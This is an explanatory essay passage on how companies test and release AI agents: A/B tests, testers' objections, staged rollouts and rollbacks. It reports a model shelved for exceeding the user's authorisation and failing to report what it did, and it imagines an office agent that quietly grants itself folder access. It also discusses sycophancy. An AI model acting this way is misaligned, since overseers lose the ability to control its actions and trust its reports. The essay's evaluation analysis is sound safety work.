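- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the review, and hands-on testing would count for more.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
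- The company would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The volunteers might find problems that a small A/B test misses, but they would be no more typical of users than dogfood users are.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI's review has since extended to models that only its own staff use, so a trial among employees can no longer be an agent's first safety test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that researchers contain a model in a sandbox while they develop it. The company then tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely during internal use, and adds further protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases the model to the public.

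In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done.

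Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Users might well have liked this model. If an office agent can't open a shared folder it needs for a report, a persistent version might give itself access, finish the report and not mention how. The employee sees a finished report and clicks thumbs-up. An A/B test based on ratings and completed tasks would favour the version that broke the rules, so a company has to test separately whether the agent stays within its limits and reports honestly.

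The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise that bad behaviour could block a launch. But two evaluations had measured the problem this time, so the decision doesn't show what the company would do if its only evidence were a few testers' unease, as in April 2025. OpenAI has also not published any A/B results for GPT-6.1 Astra that its safety staff would have had to overrule.

### When testers and the test disagree

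There is a good case for following the A/B test even when testers object. Testers are few, they know the old version well and they may simply dislike change. They also tend to share the tastes of the team that built the agent. If they can block a release that thousands of users preferred, a few insiders are deciding for everyone else. Relying on metrics the company chose in advance prevents this, and it also protects testers from pressure to approve a release that a manager wants.

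The GPT-4o case may also make testers look more reliable than they are. People remember the testers' doubts about that update because it went wrong. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about releases that turned out fine, and the value of a warning depends on that rate. For example, if 10 of 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, testers might object to 8 of those 10. If they also object to 45 of the 90 sound updates, only 15% of their objections are right. If they object to only 5 of the sound updates, 62% of their objections are right.

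Testers can notice things that nobody thought to measure. Each new version may have faults that nobody foresaw, and a larger A/B test doesn't help find them because its metrics cover only the faults that somebody did foresee.

When testers object to a release that did well in an A/B test, the result counts against them only if the test could have shown that they were right. If they say that answers have become too slow to be useful, and users complete as many tasks as before, the test is good evidence against them. Higher ratings are no evidence against a complaint that the agent has started to flatter people, because flattery would also raise ratings. The favourable A/B result in April 2025 therefore gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss a complaint about the model's manner.

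A company can respect both arguments by letting testers delay a release but not veto it. An objection would pause the launch for a few days while someone finds a way to measure the problem. If testers have a vague feeling about the tone, for example, an engineer could ask both versions for an opinion on the same 200 plans, half of them bad, and have reviewers count how often each version praises a bad one. If the new version does so more often, the company stops the release. If nobody can find a measurable difference, the company records the objection and rolls out the release in small steps.

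Testers should write down their concerns before they see the A/B results, so that they don't hold back because the numbers look good. After a year, the company can compare these notes with what happened and judge how much weight to give its testers' concerns.

### Releasing in stages and going back

A staged rollout limits the harm from a fault that every test has missed. The invented company might give a new version to 40 employees for three days, then to 200 for a week, and then to everyone. In the first group's 70 or so tasks, a fault that affects 1% of tasks has only a 51% chance of appearing at all, so this stage reliably catches only common faults. The same fault would almost certainly appear in the second group's 600 or so tasks, but someone would still have to notice it.

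The company should decide beforehand what will stop the rollout, who can stop it and how quickly. For example, it might return all users to the old version immediately after a single disclosure of confidential data, but respond to a rise in reopened tickets by pausing the rollout until someone has read the logs. The person on duty should be able to order the immediate return to the old version without calling a meeting.

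Rolling back requires a working copy of the whole old system, including its prompt, tools and search index. If the new version has changed the format of the stored notes, the old one may not be able to read them. OpenAI's rollback took about a day even though the previous version was ready, so it is also worth preparing a quicker partial remedy, such as OpenAI's change to the system prompt. Neither remedy undoes what the agent has already done. After a rollback, the invented company would still have to find the tickets that went to the wrong team and tell the employees who had received wrong answers.

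Some ratings collected during a faulty release praise that version's behaviour. If the ratings enter the next training set without a label identifying the release, the fault can return in the next version. Engineers can exclude the approving ratings but keep the complaints, which show what to correct.

How far back engineers have to go depends on how they train the model. Nie and colleagues trained each version from Llama 3.1, so a fault could carry over from one version to the next only through the data and reward models. Jackson and colleagues update the weights of Cursor's current model as often as every five hours, so a fault can also persist in the weights. If the fault takes a week to discover, the engineers may have to discard more than 30 later updates to remove it.
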